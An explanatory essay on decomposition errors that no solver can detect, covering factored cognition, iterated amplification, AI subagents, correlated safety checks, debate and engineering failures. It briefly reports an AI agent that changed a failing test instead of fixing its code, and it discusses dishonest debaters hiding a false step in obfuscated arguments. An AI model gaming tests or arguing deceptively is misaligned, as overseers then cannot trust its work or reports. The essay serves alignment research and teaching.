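# Errors in splitting a problem that nobody working on one part can detect

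## Splitting a problem into parts and delegating them

Problem decomposition means dividing a problem into smaller ones whose combined answers should answer the original. Companies and laboratories have long worked this way, and in the last few years AI systems have begun to do so too, with one program delegating parts of a job to others. A division can be wrong even if everyone does their own part correctly, because it omits something or separates parts that depend on each other. Such errors matter particularly to AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems safe and faithful to human intentions, because several of their plans consist of splitting very hard questions into parts and giving the parts to machines.

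### Splitter, solver and combiner

A split has two components, the division of a problem into subtasks and the rule for combining their answers. Suppose a teacher is arranging a museum visit for thirty children. She decides the job consists of booking a coach, buying tickets and making packed lunches, and she asks three parents to take one task each. The parent booking the coach gets the date, the head count and a pick-up time. The parent buying tickets gets the date and the head count, and the parent making lunches gets the head count and a list of allergies. When all three have reported back, the teacher writes a timetable and sends it to the families.

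The teacher is the splitter, because she decides how the problem divides, and each parent is a solver. The teacher is also the combiner, but the school secretary could collect the replies instead, or a simple rule could combine them ("the visit goes ahead if all three say yes"). A solver's local view is the instructions, inputs and any context that the solver sees. The lunch-maker's local view contains the allergies and nothing about the coach. If she overlooks an allergy on the list, she makes a subtask error, which is a wrong answer by the standard of her own instructions. However carefully she makes the lunches, that probably can't show her whether a coach, tickets and lunches were the right things to ask for.

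Large problems get split more than once. The parent responsible for the coach might ask a neighbour to compare prices and a colleague to look into insurance, which would make that parent the splitter for that part of the job. The top-level split is the first division of the whole problem, here into coach, tickets and lunches, and all later divisions depend on it.

### Why people split problems

The most obvious reason to delegate parts of a problem is to save time. In IBM's *When one AI model isn't enough*, Eugene Vinitsky of New York University described the ideal case, in which N agents finish a job N times as fast as one, provided that the job divides into parts that can run at the same time. (An agent is an AI model that takes actions by itself, such as searching the web or editing files.) Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *How we built our multi-agent research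 system* (2025) that parallel work cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries. The Chinese company DeepSeek has reported a smaller gain for an early prototype that assigns tasks to parallel agents. According to *DeepSeek представила архитектуру ИИ-суперагента* (2026), the prototype did one job in under 16 minutes where the usual method took more than 29, though DeepSeek published little about that job. Savings like these depend on Vinitsky's condition, just as the parents can book the coach and the tickets on the same evening only because the teacher has already fixed the date.

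A second reason is limited attention. No one can keep a hundred-page design in mind while judging one of its bridges, and language models have a comparable limit, the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Vinitsky notes that performance falls as the input grows, often well before the window is full. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin reports that at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, an agent working alone on a long job either concentrates on the piece in front of it and drifts from the goal, or keeps to the goal and does the piece badly. Cursor therefore has planner agents divide up the goal without writing code, and worker agents write the code without planning. Lin suspects that giving each agent less to keep in context explains more of the benefit than parallel work does.

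People also split problems because the parts are easier to check than the whole. Niranjan Balasubramanian, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University whom IBM also interviewed, points out that when each agent has its own role, engineers can trace a failure to where it arose. Some also hope that splitting will help people evaluate solutions to problems that no single person can judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of two rival designs for a city's public transport. Hardly anyone can tell from the plans which design would leave the city better off in thirty years, but a competent person can compare a forecast of construction costs with what similar projects cost, or check an estimate of waiting times. These checks are useful, but they cover only the parts that were chosen, so sound estimates of cost and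 waiting time don't show whether someone should also have asked about noise.

Splitting also has drawbacks. Anthropic found that its multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as an ordinary chat. In its more recent guide for programmers, *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026), the company advises against delegating when each step needs the full output of the step before, or when two agents would edit the same file.

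### Factored cognition

Factored cognition is a research programme that studies whether hard thinking in general, not only work with obvious parts, can be done as many small, self-contained subtasks. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, named the programme and ran most of its early experiments.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* begins with a thought experiment in which you have fifteen minutes at a computer to answer a question and can delegate tasks to up to a hundred copies of yourself. Each copy is as able and willing as you are and has fifteen minutes of its own, but the copies work so fast that you get their answers immediately. You could answer many more questions this way than alone. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. If each copy can also call on a hundred copies, the tree gains another ten thousand, though none of them thinks for longer than fifteen minutes. Ought set out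 to study which tasks such a tree could do and which it could not. A problem that people normally solve by becoming familiar with it over months is an obvious candidate for the second group, since no one in the tree has time to become familiar with it.

Alignment researchers took this up for two reasons, supervision and scale. Ought's tutorial chapter *Factored Cognition* contrasts systems that people supervise by their final results with systems whose separate reasoning steps people can understand and supervise directly. If a model reasons in small, explicit steps, a person can inspect a step and object to it. Ought also wanted to use machine learning for deliberation, which required records of people deliberating in a form a model could learn from. The only concrete form it knew of was explicit actions in narrow contexts. A model that has learned these actions can repeat them far more often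 than people could.

The phrase "self-contained subtask" has a fairly strict sense in this programme. The instructions and inputs that come with the subtask must be enough for a capable solver to do it without knowing what the answer is for. Ought speaks of "small and mostly context-free contributions" from agents who lack the big picture, and the word "mostly" concedes that the condition holds by degrees. In experiments with people, Ought had to enforce it. Participants typically had 90 seconds for each question in a tree of questions, and because the hurry seemed to make the problems harder than necessary, the organisers came to favour a cap on text, such as 400 characters in and out. (A looser design, the relay, let each person work on the whole problem for ten minutes and pass notes to the next.)

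Members of an ordinary team usually know what the work is for, and they talk to one another. The parent who books the coach for a school trip knows that the passengers are children, even if the teacher didn't mention it, and can ring her if something looks odd. Someone told only to "find the price of a 32-seat vehicle for 14 May" can return a good price and has no reason to ring anyone.

### Iterated amplification

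Iterated amplification is a method for training AI models that turns Ought's thought experiment into a procedure, and it gave factored cognition much of its importance for alignment. It is meant for tasks that lack a training signal. A chess model can learn from wins and losses, and a model that labels photographs can learn from human labels. Neither signal is available for economic policy or the security of a very large computer network, because no person can judge the behaviour well and the consequences take years to appear. Christiano and colleagues proposed building a signal for such tasks out of easier judgements.

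A person, H, receives a question Q. H writes a sub-question, a copy of the current model X answers it, and H uses the reply to write the next one. After a fixed number of rounds, H answers Q. The developers then train X to produce that final answer directly from Q. At first X's replies are noise, so H effectively works alone and X learns H's simplest answers. H can then use X's answers to break slightly harder questions into simple pieces, X learns the answers to those as well, and the cycle continues. One person could never supply enough examples, so a second model learns to imitate how H chooses sub-questions and combines the replies. If everything goes well, the result approximates the answers of a very large team of copies of H.

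The authors tested the method on five artificial problems. In one, the model receives a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to work out where an item lands after many shuffles. Write σᵏ(x) for the place of item x after k shuffles. Then

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)),

which is to say that to find where x lands after twenty shuffles, one can ask where it lands after ten and then where *that* item lands after ten more. (An odd number takes one extra shuffle.) Both sub-questions are self-contained, and the split is correct by algebra. The model learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, against tens of millions of worked answers for ordinary training.

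In the paper's experiments, a hand-written program, not a person, split problems whose correct split was already known. The paper acknowledges that the results don't show whether people can split interesting real problems. The method assumes that they can, though only in the modest sense that a person coordinating several copies of a model does at least slightly better than one copy alone. The paper supports this assumption by noting that organisations often outperform individuals, and argues that copies of a model are in some ways easier to manage than staff. The copies can work one after another, their collaboration can be inefficient as long as it helps at all, and they have no careers to protect. These are fair points, but human teams still have an advantage that they don't address, because the members of a human team know the purpose of the work.

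This method has no outside measure of a good answer. Christiano and colleagues say that the task is defined only by how H divides questions and combines replies. If H judges a transport plan by asking about its cost, usefulness and risks, those questions and the weight H gives each answer determine what "better" means in the model's training. A consideration that H leaves out of the sub-questions counts only if H thinks of it when combining the replies. After training, the sub-questions are gone, because the model learned the final answers and may reach them in a quite different way. This is in tension with Ought's first motive, which is to have steps that a person can inspect.

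### Lead agents and subagents

Present AI products divide work in a way that resembles factored cognition, mostly for the practical reasons of speed and attention. A lead agent receives the user's request, splits it, and writes a brief for each of several subagents, so it is both splitter and combiner. According to *Create custom subagents*, Anthropic's manual for this feature of its programming tool Claude Code, a subagent's local view contains a general instruction for its type, the lead agent's brief, and in most cases the project's standing notes and a snapshot of the state of its files. It does not include the user's conversation with the lead agent or the files the lead agent has already read. When the subagent finishes, the lead agent receives a summary but not the working. Subagents can launch other subagents, down to five levels, and only the topmost one's summary reaches the main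 conversation. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that subagents could not talk to one another. Later versions let some of them send messages to a list of other agents, and users can also start a "fork", a copy that inherits the whole conversation. The isolation is therefore a design choice, and developers have been loosening it in places.

Such a system depends heavily on the instructions each agent receives. When Anthropic first built its research product, the lead agent wrote short instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent then investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. All three had followed their instructions. Anthropic fixed this by having the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Lin describes a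 similar failure one level up, in which two planner agents with no record of each other built the same concept differently in different parts of one program. Cursor now instructs its planners to ensure that no two branches of the work decide the same question. Engineers could see both faults afterwards because duplicated searches and code leave traces.

### Delegating alignment research

Automated alignment research is research, done largely by AI agents, on making AI systems safe and faithful to human intentions. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, for example, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that propose ideas, run experiments and revise their approach to the open problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it.

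On a problem of that size, people can compare the agents with human researchers, and Wen and colleagues report that the agents did better. It is much less clear what to compare when the question is whether a particular AI system is safe. Some person or agent has to divide that question into research tasks, and someone has to combine the many results into a single judgement of how likely the system is to be safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives reasons to expect errors in the results themselves. Mistakes may be concentrated where human reviewers are least likely to catch them, and agents that share weights and training data may make the same mistakes more often than people would. But if none of this happens and every agent does its part correctly, and the alignment problem was split in a way that doesn't suit it, would anyone find out before relying on the answer?

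That depends partly on how much the split affects the result. People sometimes claim that the top-level split limits results more than the work on the subtasks does. This is plausible but needs testing, because several of the experiments people cite for it were not designed to separate the two effects.

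## When a wrong split is invisible to everyone working on a part

Suppose one of the thirty children on the museum visit uses a wheelchair, and the teacher forgets this when she divides up the work. The split is wrong because it leaves out the lift the coach needs. The parent who books the coach gets a date, a head count and a pick-up time. The parent would get the same three items if every child could climb the steps, and then the split would be right. So the parent can't tell from the brief whether the coach needs a lift.

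The following definition generalises this case. Suppose a split is wrong for a problem, and let vᵢ be solver i's local view. The error is hidden from solver i if some other problem, for which the same split is right, would give solver i the same vᵢ. A hidden split error is one that is hidden from every solver.

### What a solver can conclude from its own view

A solver that sees only its local view has to judge the split from vᵢ, so any fixed rule it uses gives the same verdict on two problems that produce the same vᵢ. If it objects to the split, it will be right about the wheelchair class and wrong about the other one, and if it doesn't object, it will miss the error in the wheelchair class. Objecting at random doesn't help either, because a parent who objects to 30% of such briefs will catch about 30% of the wrong splits and also object to about 30% of the right ones.

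Computer scientists reason the same way about machines that have to reach agreement by sending messages. *Byzantine Consensus in the Common Case* (2019) calls two runs of a system indistinguishable to a process if the process is in the same state in both. The process knows only what is true in every run it can't distinguish from the current one. By that standard, the parent doesn't know whether the split is right.

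The solver can still guess from how often splits are wrong when a brief looks like this one. Imagine 1,000 briefs with identical wording, 50 of which come from a wrong split. A solver that queries all of them catches the 50 errors and raises 950 false alarms. If it queries 100 at random, it catches about 5 and raises about 95. One alarm in twenty is justified in both cases, and no amount of care in reading the brief will improve that. Some briefs are more suspicious than others, of course. In general,

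odds that the split is wrong, given v = (odds before seeing v) × P(v | wrong split) / P(v | right split).

An error is hidden if a right split could also have produced what someone working on a part sees. That person may therefore have evidence of a hidden error, but not proof. For example, if wrong splits produce a certain odd-looking brief ten times as often as right ones do, receiving that brief raises the odds that the split is wrong tenfold.

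Judging from a partial view can cause false alarms. *SheetMind* (2025), a study of AI agents that edit spreadsheets, includes a checking agent that had to judge after each step whether the workbook now satisfied the subtask. It marked every correct intermediate step as a failure because later steps were still to come, and a half-finished workbook doesn't show whether more steps will follow.

Two objections to the argument have some force. The first is that solvers have general knowledge as well as a brief. A parent who has organised school trips, for example, may know that someone in most year groups needs step-free access. Such knowledge rules out some of the problems that could lie behind the brief, so the "other problem" in the definition has to be one that the solver's general knowledge leaves open. An expert may therefore detect an error that a novice can't. The second objection is that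 solvers can ask questions, and the answers then become part of the view. The argument covers only what a solver can tell from a given view, so it isn't a reason to avoid enlarging that view.

### Errors that appear when solvers pool their views

Solvers who can't detect an error separately might detect it together, so hidden split errors come in two strengths. In the weak form each solver's view has an innocent explanation, meaning a problem for which the split is right, but no single innocent explanation fits all the views. In the strong form one does:

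- weak: for each i there is a right-split problem Pᵢ that would produce vᵢ, but no one right-split problem would produce v₁, v₂, …, vₙ together;
- strong: one right-split problem P would produce all of v₁, v₂, …, vₙ.

In a small example of the weak form, an administrator runs three programs on a machine with 100 GB of memory. Each program gets a settings file that states the machine's total memory and allows the program up to 40 GB. Each program needs its full 40 GB and never exceeds it. Each file makes sense by itself, since the other two programs might have 30 GB each. Together the programs need 120 GB, so the machine runs out of memory. Someone has to see all three files to find the error, because any two programs need only 80 GB and the third might be small.

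In *Contextuality* (2020), the Oxford computer scientist Samson Abramsky describes a general form of this mismatch, in which data are "locally consistent, but globally inconsistent". His main subject is quantum physics, where experimenters can't measure every property of a particle together. Suppose several observers each record some features of a system. Their records are locally consistent if any two observers agree about the features they both recorded, and globally consistent if a single description of the whole system matches every record. Records can be locally consistent without being globally consistent. Abramsky illustrates this with the Penrose tribar, a drawing of a triangular object made of three square beams. A carpenter could build any corner of it, and neighbouring corners agree about the beam they share, but nobody could build the whole object. The memory settings fail in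 much the same way, if "consistent" means that the machine could satisfy them. *Contextuality, Cohomology and Paradox* (2015) describes the same pattern outside quantum physics, in databases and constraint problems.

Social psychologists have studied a similar problem in human groups, called a hidden profile, since the 1980s. The experimenters give some facts to every member of a group and other facts to only one member. The shared facts favour a wrong answer, all the facts together support the right one, and nobody learns that the others hold different information. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted the design for AI agents. In one of their tasks, four agents choose between three places of refuge. All four read that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers,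 and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also reads that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another that a dam upstream will release water in a minute. The other two each hold half of the information that a burning obstruction lies on the way to East Town's tunnel. Only North Hill, which also has a driveway, is safe.

On three tasks of this kind, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose correctly less than 1% of the time before they talked, 23% after discussion, and 73% when one agent had all the facts. Human groups improved from 12.5% to 38.5% after discussion, while people with all the facts reached 60.4%. This agrees with a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod. According to *Consilience* (2026), it found that groups spend much more of their discussion on facts everyone already has than on facts only some members have, and reach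 the right answer less often than groups with full information. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, Li and colleagues report that groups of agents with divided facts were correct 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts.

The size of that gap depends partly on how the researchers chose the tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote most of them, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with only some of them. The models named in the paper, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also more than a year old. The design differs from a delegated project because every agent faces the whole question and only the facts are split. Still, the experiment shows that pooling the facts fixes the weak form. When the researchers had every agent share all its facts in the first round, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for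 GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner is a real case with some of the same features. The aircraft had a new control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down in certain conditions. According to Fox Business' *FAA approved Boeing's 737 Max but failed to properly review it*, 346 people died in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, in which MCAS had triggered by accident. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, then asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, to review the certification. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes a procedure that divided the approval by what had changed since the previous model. Engineers had to reassess the changed parts and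 whatever those changes affected, and could leave the rest alone. The panel found that the engineers had followed this procedure and that it worked for separate changes, but that it did not deal adequately with cumulative effects or with how systems worked together. The procedure did not require anyone to analyse all the interactions at the level of the whole aircraft.

The information that would have shown the danger apparently existed, but in pieces. The panel, as quoted by FlightGlobal, says that discussions of MCAS were "so fragmented" and went to such "disconnected groups" that people had difficulty recognising its implications. This is how the weak form would look in a large organisation, though it isn't a pure case because some of the parts were also wrong. The panel found that some existing rules and methods on system integration and human factors were out of date, or that the certification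 had applied them only partly or not at all. It also writes in its covering letter that, as systems become more complex, complying with every applicable regulation "does not necessarily ensure safety", which applies to any divided approval process.

### Errors that remain when every view is pooled

A numerical example shows why the strong form is harder to deal with. A company has three automatic checks meant to stop bad cases, such as requests for help with a crime, and wants to know how often a bad case will slip past all three. The splitter asks three teams to measure one check each, and the combiner multiplies the results. Each team correctly finds that its check misses 10% of bad cases, so the combiner reports 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

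Now suppose that 5% of bad cases defeat all three checks, perhaps because they are in a language that none of the checks handles. On the other 95%, each check misses 1 case in 19, independently of the other two. Each team still measures

0.05 + 0.95 × 1/19 = 0.05 + 0.05 = 10%.

But the rate at which all three miss together is

0.05 + 0.95 × (1/19)³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5.01%.

That is some fifty times the reported figure. Out of 100,000 bad cases, the company expects 100 to get through and about 5,014 do.

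No team made a mistake, and the teams would learn nothing by meeting to compare reports. Three reports of 10% are consistent with checks that fail independently, where multiplying is correct, and equally consistent with the case just described. They are consistent with any joint miss rate from zero, if no bad case ever gets past all three checks, up to 10%, if all three always miss the same cases. The splitter got 0.1% by assuming independence when combining the reports, and had asked nobody to test that assumption. The same assumption matters whenever developers rely on several layers of protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that layered safety techniques help only to the extent that they fail in different conditions, and that techniques with identical failures would add nothing to one another.

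Whether an error is strong or weak depends on what the views contain. If the teams had tested their checks on the same bad cases and listed the ones that got through, comparing two lists would have revealed the problem. About 53 cases in 1,000 would have appeared on both lists, compared with about 10 if the checks were independent. If each team had collected its own test cases, the lists would have had no cases in common, and comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

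Testing pairs isn't always enough, however. Take three checks, A, B and C, that each miss half of all bad cases, and suppose the number of checks that miss a given case is always odd. Four patterns are then possible, and suppose they are equally likely:

| Share of bad cases | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | misses | catches | catches |
| 1/4 | catches | misses | catches |
| 1/4 | catches | catches | misses |
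| 1/4 | misses | misses | misses |

Each check misses in two of the four rows, or half of cases. Any two checks miss together only in the last row, or 1/4 of cases, which is what independence predicts (1/2 × 1/2). The other combinations of catches and misses for a pair also match independence, so a laboratory that tested A with B, B with C and A with C would find each pair independent. But all three checks miss together in 1/4 of cases, twice the 1/8 expected if all three were independent.

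Even if any nine of ten checks are fully independent, all ten can still miss together twice as often as the product of their miss rates. Testing pairs limits the damage, because three checks can't all miss more often than two of them do. If three checks each miss 10% of bad cases and every pair is independent, any two both miss 1% of bad cases, so all three miss at most 1%. That could still be ten times the 0.1% that multiplying gives, but it rules out the 5% in the earlier example. Patterns like the one in the table are also rather contrived. A blind spot that several checks share will usually show up in pairs, if someone tests the pairs on the same cases.

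### Errors that a solver could have caught

Many wrong splits go uncorrected even though a solver had enough information to object. People easily confuse these with hidden errors, since nobody speaks up in either case. An error isn't hidden from a solver if, with the same information, more time, permission to comment on the split, or a reward for doing so could have brought it to light. The parent booking the coach could spend a month on the brief, with a prize for finding a fault, and still not learn about the wheelchair. But if the teacher had attached a class list that mentioned it on page four, a parent with ten minutes might miss the note, and one with an hour would probably find it.

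In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) describe how goals and schedules keep people quiet. They note that accidents can result from working parts that interact in unsafe ways, and that employees who all do their jobs reliably may still compromise safety if the jobs serve other goals. Their main example is NASA's space shuttle programme before the loss of *Columbia*. Foam had been coming off the shuttle's external tank at lift-off for two decades, and the engineers knew about it without fully understanding it. Meanwhile, managers gave all shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to a launch on which the space station's schedule depended. More evidence that the problem existed would have helped little, because the engineers needed time to deal with it and managers who would accept a delay.

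The experiments of Li and colleagues include a case between the two kinds. Their agents held the decisive facts and could use them, but had no reason to think that the others lacked them. On the three tasks where discussion took GPT-4.1 agents to 23%, telling them that their information might differ raised accuracy to 37%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 47%. A fixed routine did better. On the 18 tasks where the starting figure was 3.7%, the researchers had each agent state one or two facts that mattered and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and accuracy rose to 80%. The routine changed what the agents had to say, and so what the others could see, without supplying any new facts.

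Whether solvers can detect an error also depends on what the splitter allows them to do. If the teacher tells the parents not to ring her, they can't ask the question about step-free access that would have exposed the omission. Ought's experiments with self-contained questions deliberately imposed a similar restriction.

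## The ways a split can go wrong, and errors that resemble them

When a project gives a wrong answer, the fault may lie in the split or in the work on the parts. Better solvers can't repair a wrong split. Researchers have needed to make this distinction precise for debate, a method in which two AI systems argue before a judge by breaking a large question into smaller ones. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) requires that correct answers to the smaller questions combine into the correct answer to the large one. A debater who proposes a breakdown that the combining rule rejects loses at once, so the theory assumes the splits are right.

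Real projects have no such rule, but the requirement still works as a test afterwards. If the combined answer would have been wrong even if every solver had answered correctly by the standard of its own instructions, the split was wrong. Otherwise, a solver made the mistake. Some projects have both faults, and then correcting the solvers' mistakes still leaves a wrong answer.

### Six kinds of wrong split

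A company wants to decide which of its software subscriptions to renew, renegotiate or cancel. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) use this job to show how a task grows into a tree of smaller goals, such as finding the contracts, collecting usage figures and making prices comparable. When they reconstructed another office task that an AI agent had completed, they counted 53 goals nested up to ten levels deep. A single agent did all the work in their experiments. If a separate solver took each branch of the subscription review instead, nobody could carry a fact from one branch to the next just by remembering it.

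The simplest fault is a missing part. For example, the splitter asks one solver to list the subscriptions in the finance workbook and asks others to assess the tools on that list. But some staff have paid for tools on their own cards, and those payments aren't in the workbook. The list is complete according to the solver's instructions, and as Ritchie and colleagues point out, nothing in it reveals the gap. The solvers couldn't find it by comparing notes either, but someone could by reading the card statements or asking the staff what they use.

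Parts may also depend on each other in a way the split ignores. In the researchers' example, cancelling a cheap, barely used tool closes the budget gap but breaks an integration that another tool relies on. As an illustration with invented figures, tool A costs £50 a month and is worth £20 by itself, while tool B costs £900 and is worth £2,000, but only as long as A supplies its data. The solver reviewing A recommends cancelling it, the solver reviewing B recommends keeping it, and the company pays £900 a month for a tool that doesn't work. Keeping both would have cost £950 a month and brought in £2,020 of value. Here the two solvers could discover the error together, provided that B's paperwork lists A as its data source.

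Several parts can rest on the same assumption. Ten solvers each estimate next year's bill for a different tool, and the splitter has told them all to plan for 440 staff when there will be only 400. Every estimate, and therefore the total, comes out 10% too high. If the ten had made independent errors of about 10% on bills of equal size, many would have cancelled, and the total would typically be off by about 10%/√10, or 3%. As with the three automatic checks that shared a blind spot, comparing the reports won't expose the error. A solver who had heard about the planned job cuts could object, and so could the personnel department, if asked.

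Information can also get lost between levels. For example, a solver collecting usage figures sees that most of a tool's activity runs through service accounts, accounts used by programs rather than people. The brief asked for the number of people who log in, so the solver reports three, and a heavily used tool looks almost unused. The solver doesn't know that the service accounts matter, so it doesn't mention them to the combiner, who would know. The combiner could catch the error if the solver passed on its working, and the solver could catch it if the splitter explained what the number was for.

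Solving a part may answer a related question instead of the one the problem needs answered. Converting every contract to a monthly cost is sensible within the subtask because it makes the contracts easy to compare, but it hides the annual contract that renews itself next week. In the researchers' example, that renewal is the deadline the whole review is about. Noticing the error requires comparing the subtask's wording with the original request, and often only the splitter has both.

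The paper also has a real case of this kind. An agent had to work out how often clicks on a homepage led to views of a shop. Before looking at any values, it decided to divide clicks by shop views, inverting the rate. With 200 clicks and 50 resulting views, for instance, the rate is 25%, but the inverted fraction gives 400%. The agent noted that rates above 100% were strange and carried on. A solver told to compute a rate can always catch this inversion, because the views that result from clicks can't outnumber the clicks, but one told only to divide one column by another would get 4 and have no reason to question it.

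Finally, some questions can't be split correctly into subtasks of a given size. Suppose a publisher gives each of 300 readers one page of a detective novel and asks whether it contains a clue. A remark on page 40 about a stopped watch matters only because of a telephone call on page 210, and no reader sees both. Covering every pair of pages would take 44,850 readers, and covering every set of three would take nearly 4.5 million, while one person could read the whole book.

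Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano found a related difficulty when they tested debate with people. In *Debate update* (2020), they argue that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something even though they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write out an argument whose every step a layperson could check. An expert's concepts allow a much shorter argument, and the expert trusts those concepts partly because of experience. If this is right, splitting an expert's judgement into steps for laypeople may fail however well the splitter words them. The solvers won't notice the failure, though someone who works on a larger piece and reaches a different answer might.

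These examples show that each kind of error exists, but not how common it is. Ritchie and colleagues studied 103 tasks that their model failed before extra training and passed afterwards, and chose which cases to describe based on clarity. The kinds also overlap. For example, one could call the cancelled tool a missing part, since the split lacked a check on integrations.

### Errors that only look like a wrong split

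An ordinary subtask error is easy to recognise when someone fails to follow good instructions. One agent in the same study had to make a program reject names that are reserved words in Python. It called a function through a name that the file never defined, and 19 tests failed. When its own test exposed the fault, it changed the test instead of the code. Fixing the code would not have required dividing the work differently.

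The same kind of error is harder to recognise once other people have built on it. In a library task, an agent had to reconcile the history books with records in several files. It read part of a spreadsheet and saved a list of 44 books without checking whether it had covered the whole catalogue. After the extra training, the model confirmed that two views of the workbook held the same 347 history authors before continuing. Suppose five more solvers had worked from the list of 44 and made no mistakes of their own. The plan would have seemed to be at fault, but the split was sound, because correcting the list and having the five repeat their work would give the right result.

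That verdict depends on what the splitter asked for. If the first instruction had been to list the history books in one particular block of rows, the 44 titles could have been a correct answer, and the split would be at fault. The list and the damage would be the same either way, so an investigator needs the instructions as well as the results.

Some subtasks are ill-posed, meaning that no answer could satisfy the brief. A splitter who writes one has made a mistake, but whoever works on the subtask can detect it, because a correct split would never have produced such a brief. In another of the study's cases, an agent had to write a program that preserved certain line endings, while an existing test expected the program to strip one of them. The agent could see both demands, so it could tell that something was wrong. It had already written the correct version, but it changed the code to satisfy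 the outdated test.

### Obfuscated arguments

An obfuscated argument is even easier to confuse with a hidden split error, because people may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to point to a faulty step. In Barnes and Christiano's experiments, where people debated physics questions before human judges, the dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

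Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, an enormous number N that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that N isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors of numbers like it. In a slightly tidied version of the illustration, the dishonest debater picks some X below √N and claims that

1. N has no prime factor up to X, and
2. N has no prime factor between X and √N.

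If both claims were true, N would be prime. The honest debater knows that exactly one is false but can't tell which. Someone who could always tell could find the factor by repeatedly halving the range.

If a debater divides a range into 1,000 pieces and makes one claim about each, and only one claim is false, a judge who can check 20 claims has a 2% chance of finding it. If all 20 turn out to be true, the odds that the argument contains a flaw fall only to 98% of what they were. Honest arguments don't necessarily look better. When Barnes and Christiano had expanded less than half of two honest arguments, each already had around 30 steps. If 30 independent steps are each 99% certain, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, so the honest debater also has to admit that there could be a mistake.

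The split in this illustration is still correct. If a solver had correctly answered that one of the ranges contains a factor, the combined answer would have been correct too. The fault is a subtask error that nobody can feasibly locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a debater who breaks a problem into smaller ones and answers only one of them wrongly, when neither side can feasibly compute which one. Enough checking would eventually find that false step, but checking the steps can't reveal a hidden split error, because every step passes. For example, going through the finance workbook again won't turn up the subscriptions on staff cards.

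Barnes and Christiano also found a genuine wrong split, in which a dishonest debater made claims that were all correct but suggested a false conclusion. The rules required the honest debater to attack a single claim, and none was false. They solved this by adding a question to each round about which answer was better given all the claims made in that round, so that the debaters could dispute the combination. They had no remedy for obfuscated arguments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the search for one an active area of research. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) names obfuscated arguments as the main reason a debate might not give the same result as examining the whole argument, though it expresses optimism about the prover-estimator method.

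### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost two Mars spacecraft about ten weeks apart in 1999. Lockheed Martin Astronautics had built both for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the programme. The second loss, of Mars Polar Lander on 3 December, is the better example of a wrong split. Because the spacecraft sent no data during its descent, JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives only a probable cause, though the review board had "little doubt" about it.

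The lander had a magnetic sensor in each of its three legs, and its software was meant to stop the engines when one of them detected the ground. The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds and took two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. But the legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, and the jolt typically made the sensors give a false signal. In tests the false signal lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds on average, and any signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to produce two positive readings. The software stored the false touchdown. About a minute later, when the radar measured an altitude of 40 metres, the software began to act on touchdown signals and shut off the engines because of the stored one. By the board's account, the lander then fell and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

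The requirements for the whole spacecraft included a rule that should have prevented this. The software was not to use the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, later changed to 40. JPL found that when engineers copied the requirements into the software specification, they included everything about touchdown sensing except that rule. The programmers then wrote code that fits the specification, at least on a literal reading. The unit tests, which check each piece of code against its stated requirements, did not test for the missing rule. The lander would still have crashed if everyone had followed their own instructions perfectly. The split was therefore wrong, because a requirement had been lost between the spacecraft and software levels and the remaining requirements did not account for how the legs affected the sensors.

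The programmers couldn't see the error, but the project as a whole had the information to find it. A test of the legs had shown the false signal on 16 June 1997. Two weeks later, colleagues reviewed the touchdown code together without the engineer responsible for the sensor, who the board thought would probably have known about the signal. This is the weak form of a hidden error, which solvers can find by pooling what they know. There was another chance to find it in June 1998, when technicians unfolded the legs with the flight software running. The sensors were wired incorrectly, so the signal didn't register, and nobody repeated the test after the wiring was corrected.

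Before the landing, more than 50 senior JPL experts listed possible failures, including a premature touchdown signal. Lockheed Martin's description of how it had designed and tested the software satisfied them. Their review therefore added little protection, because it relied on the same mistaken belief about the code as the work they were reviewing.

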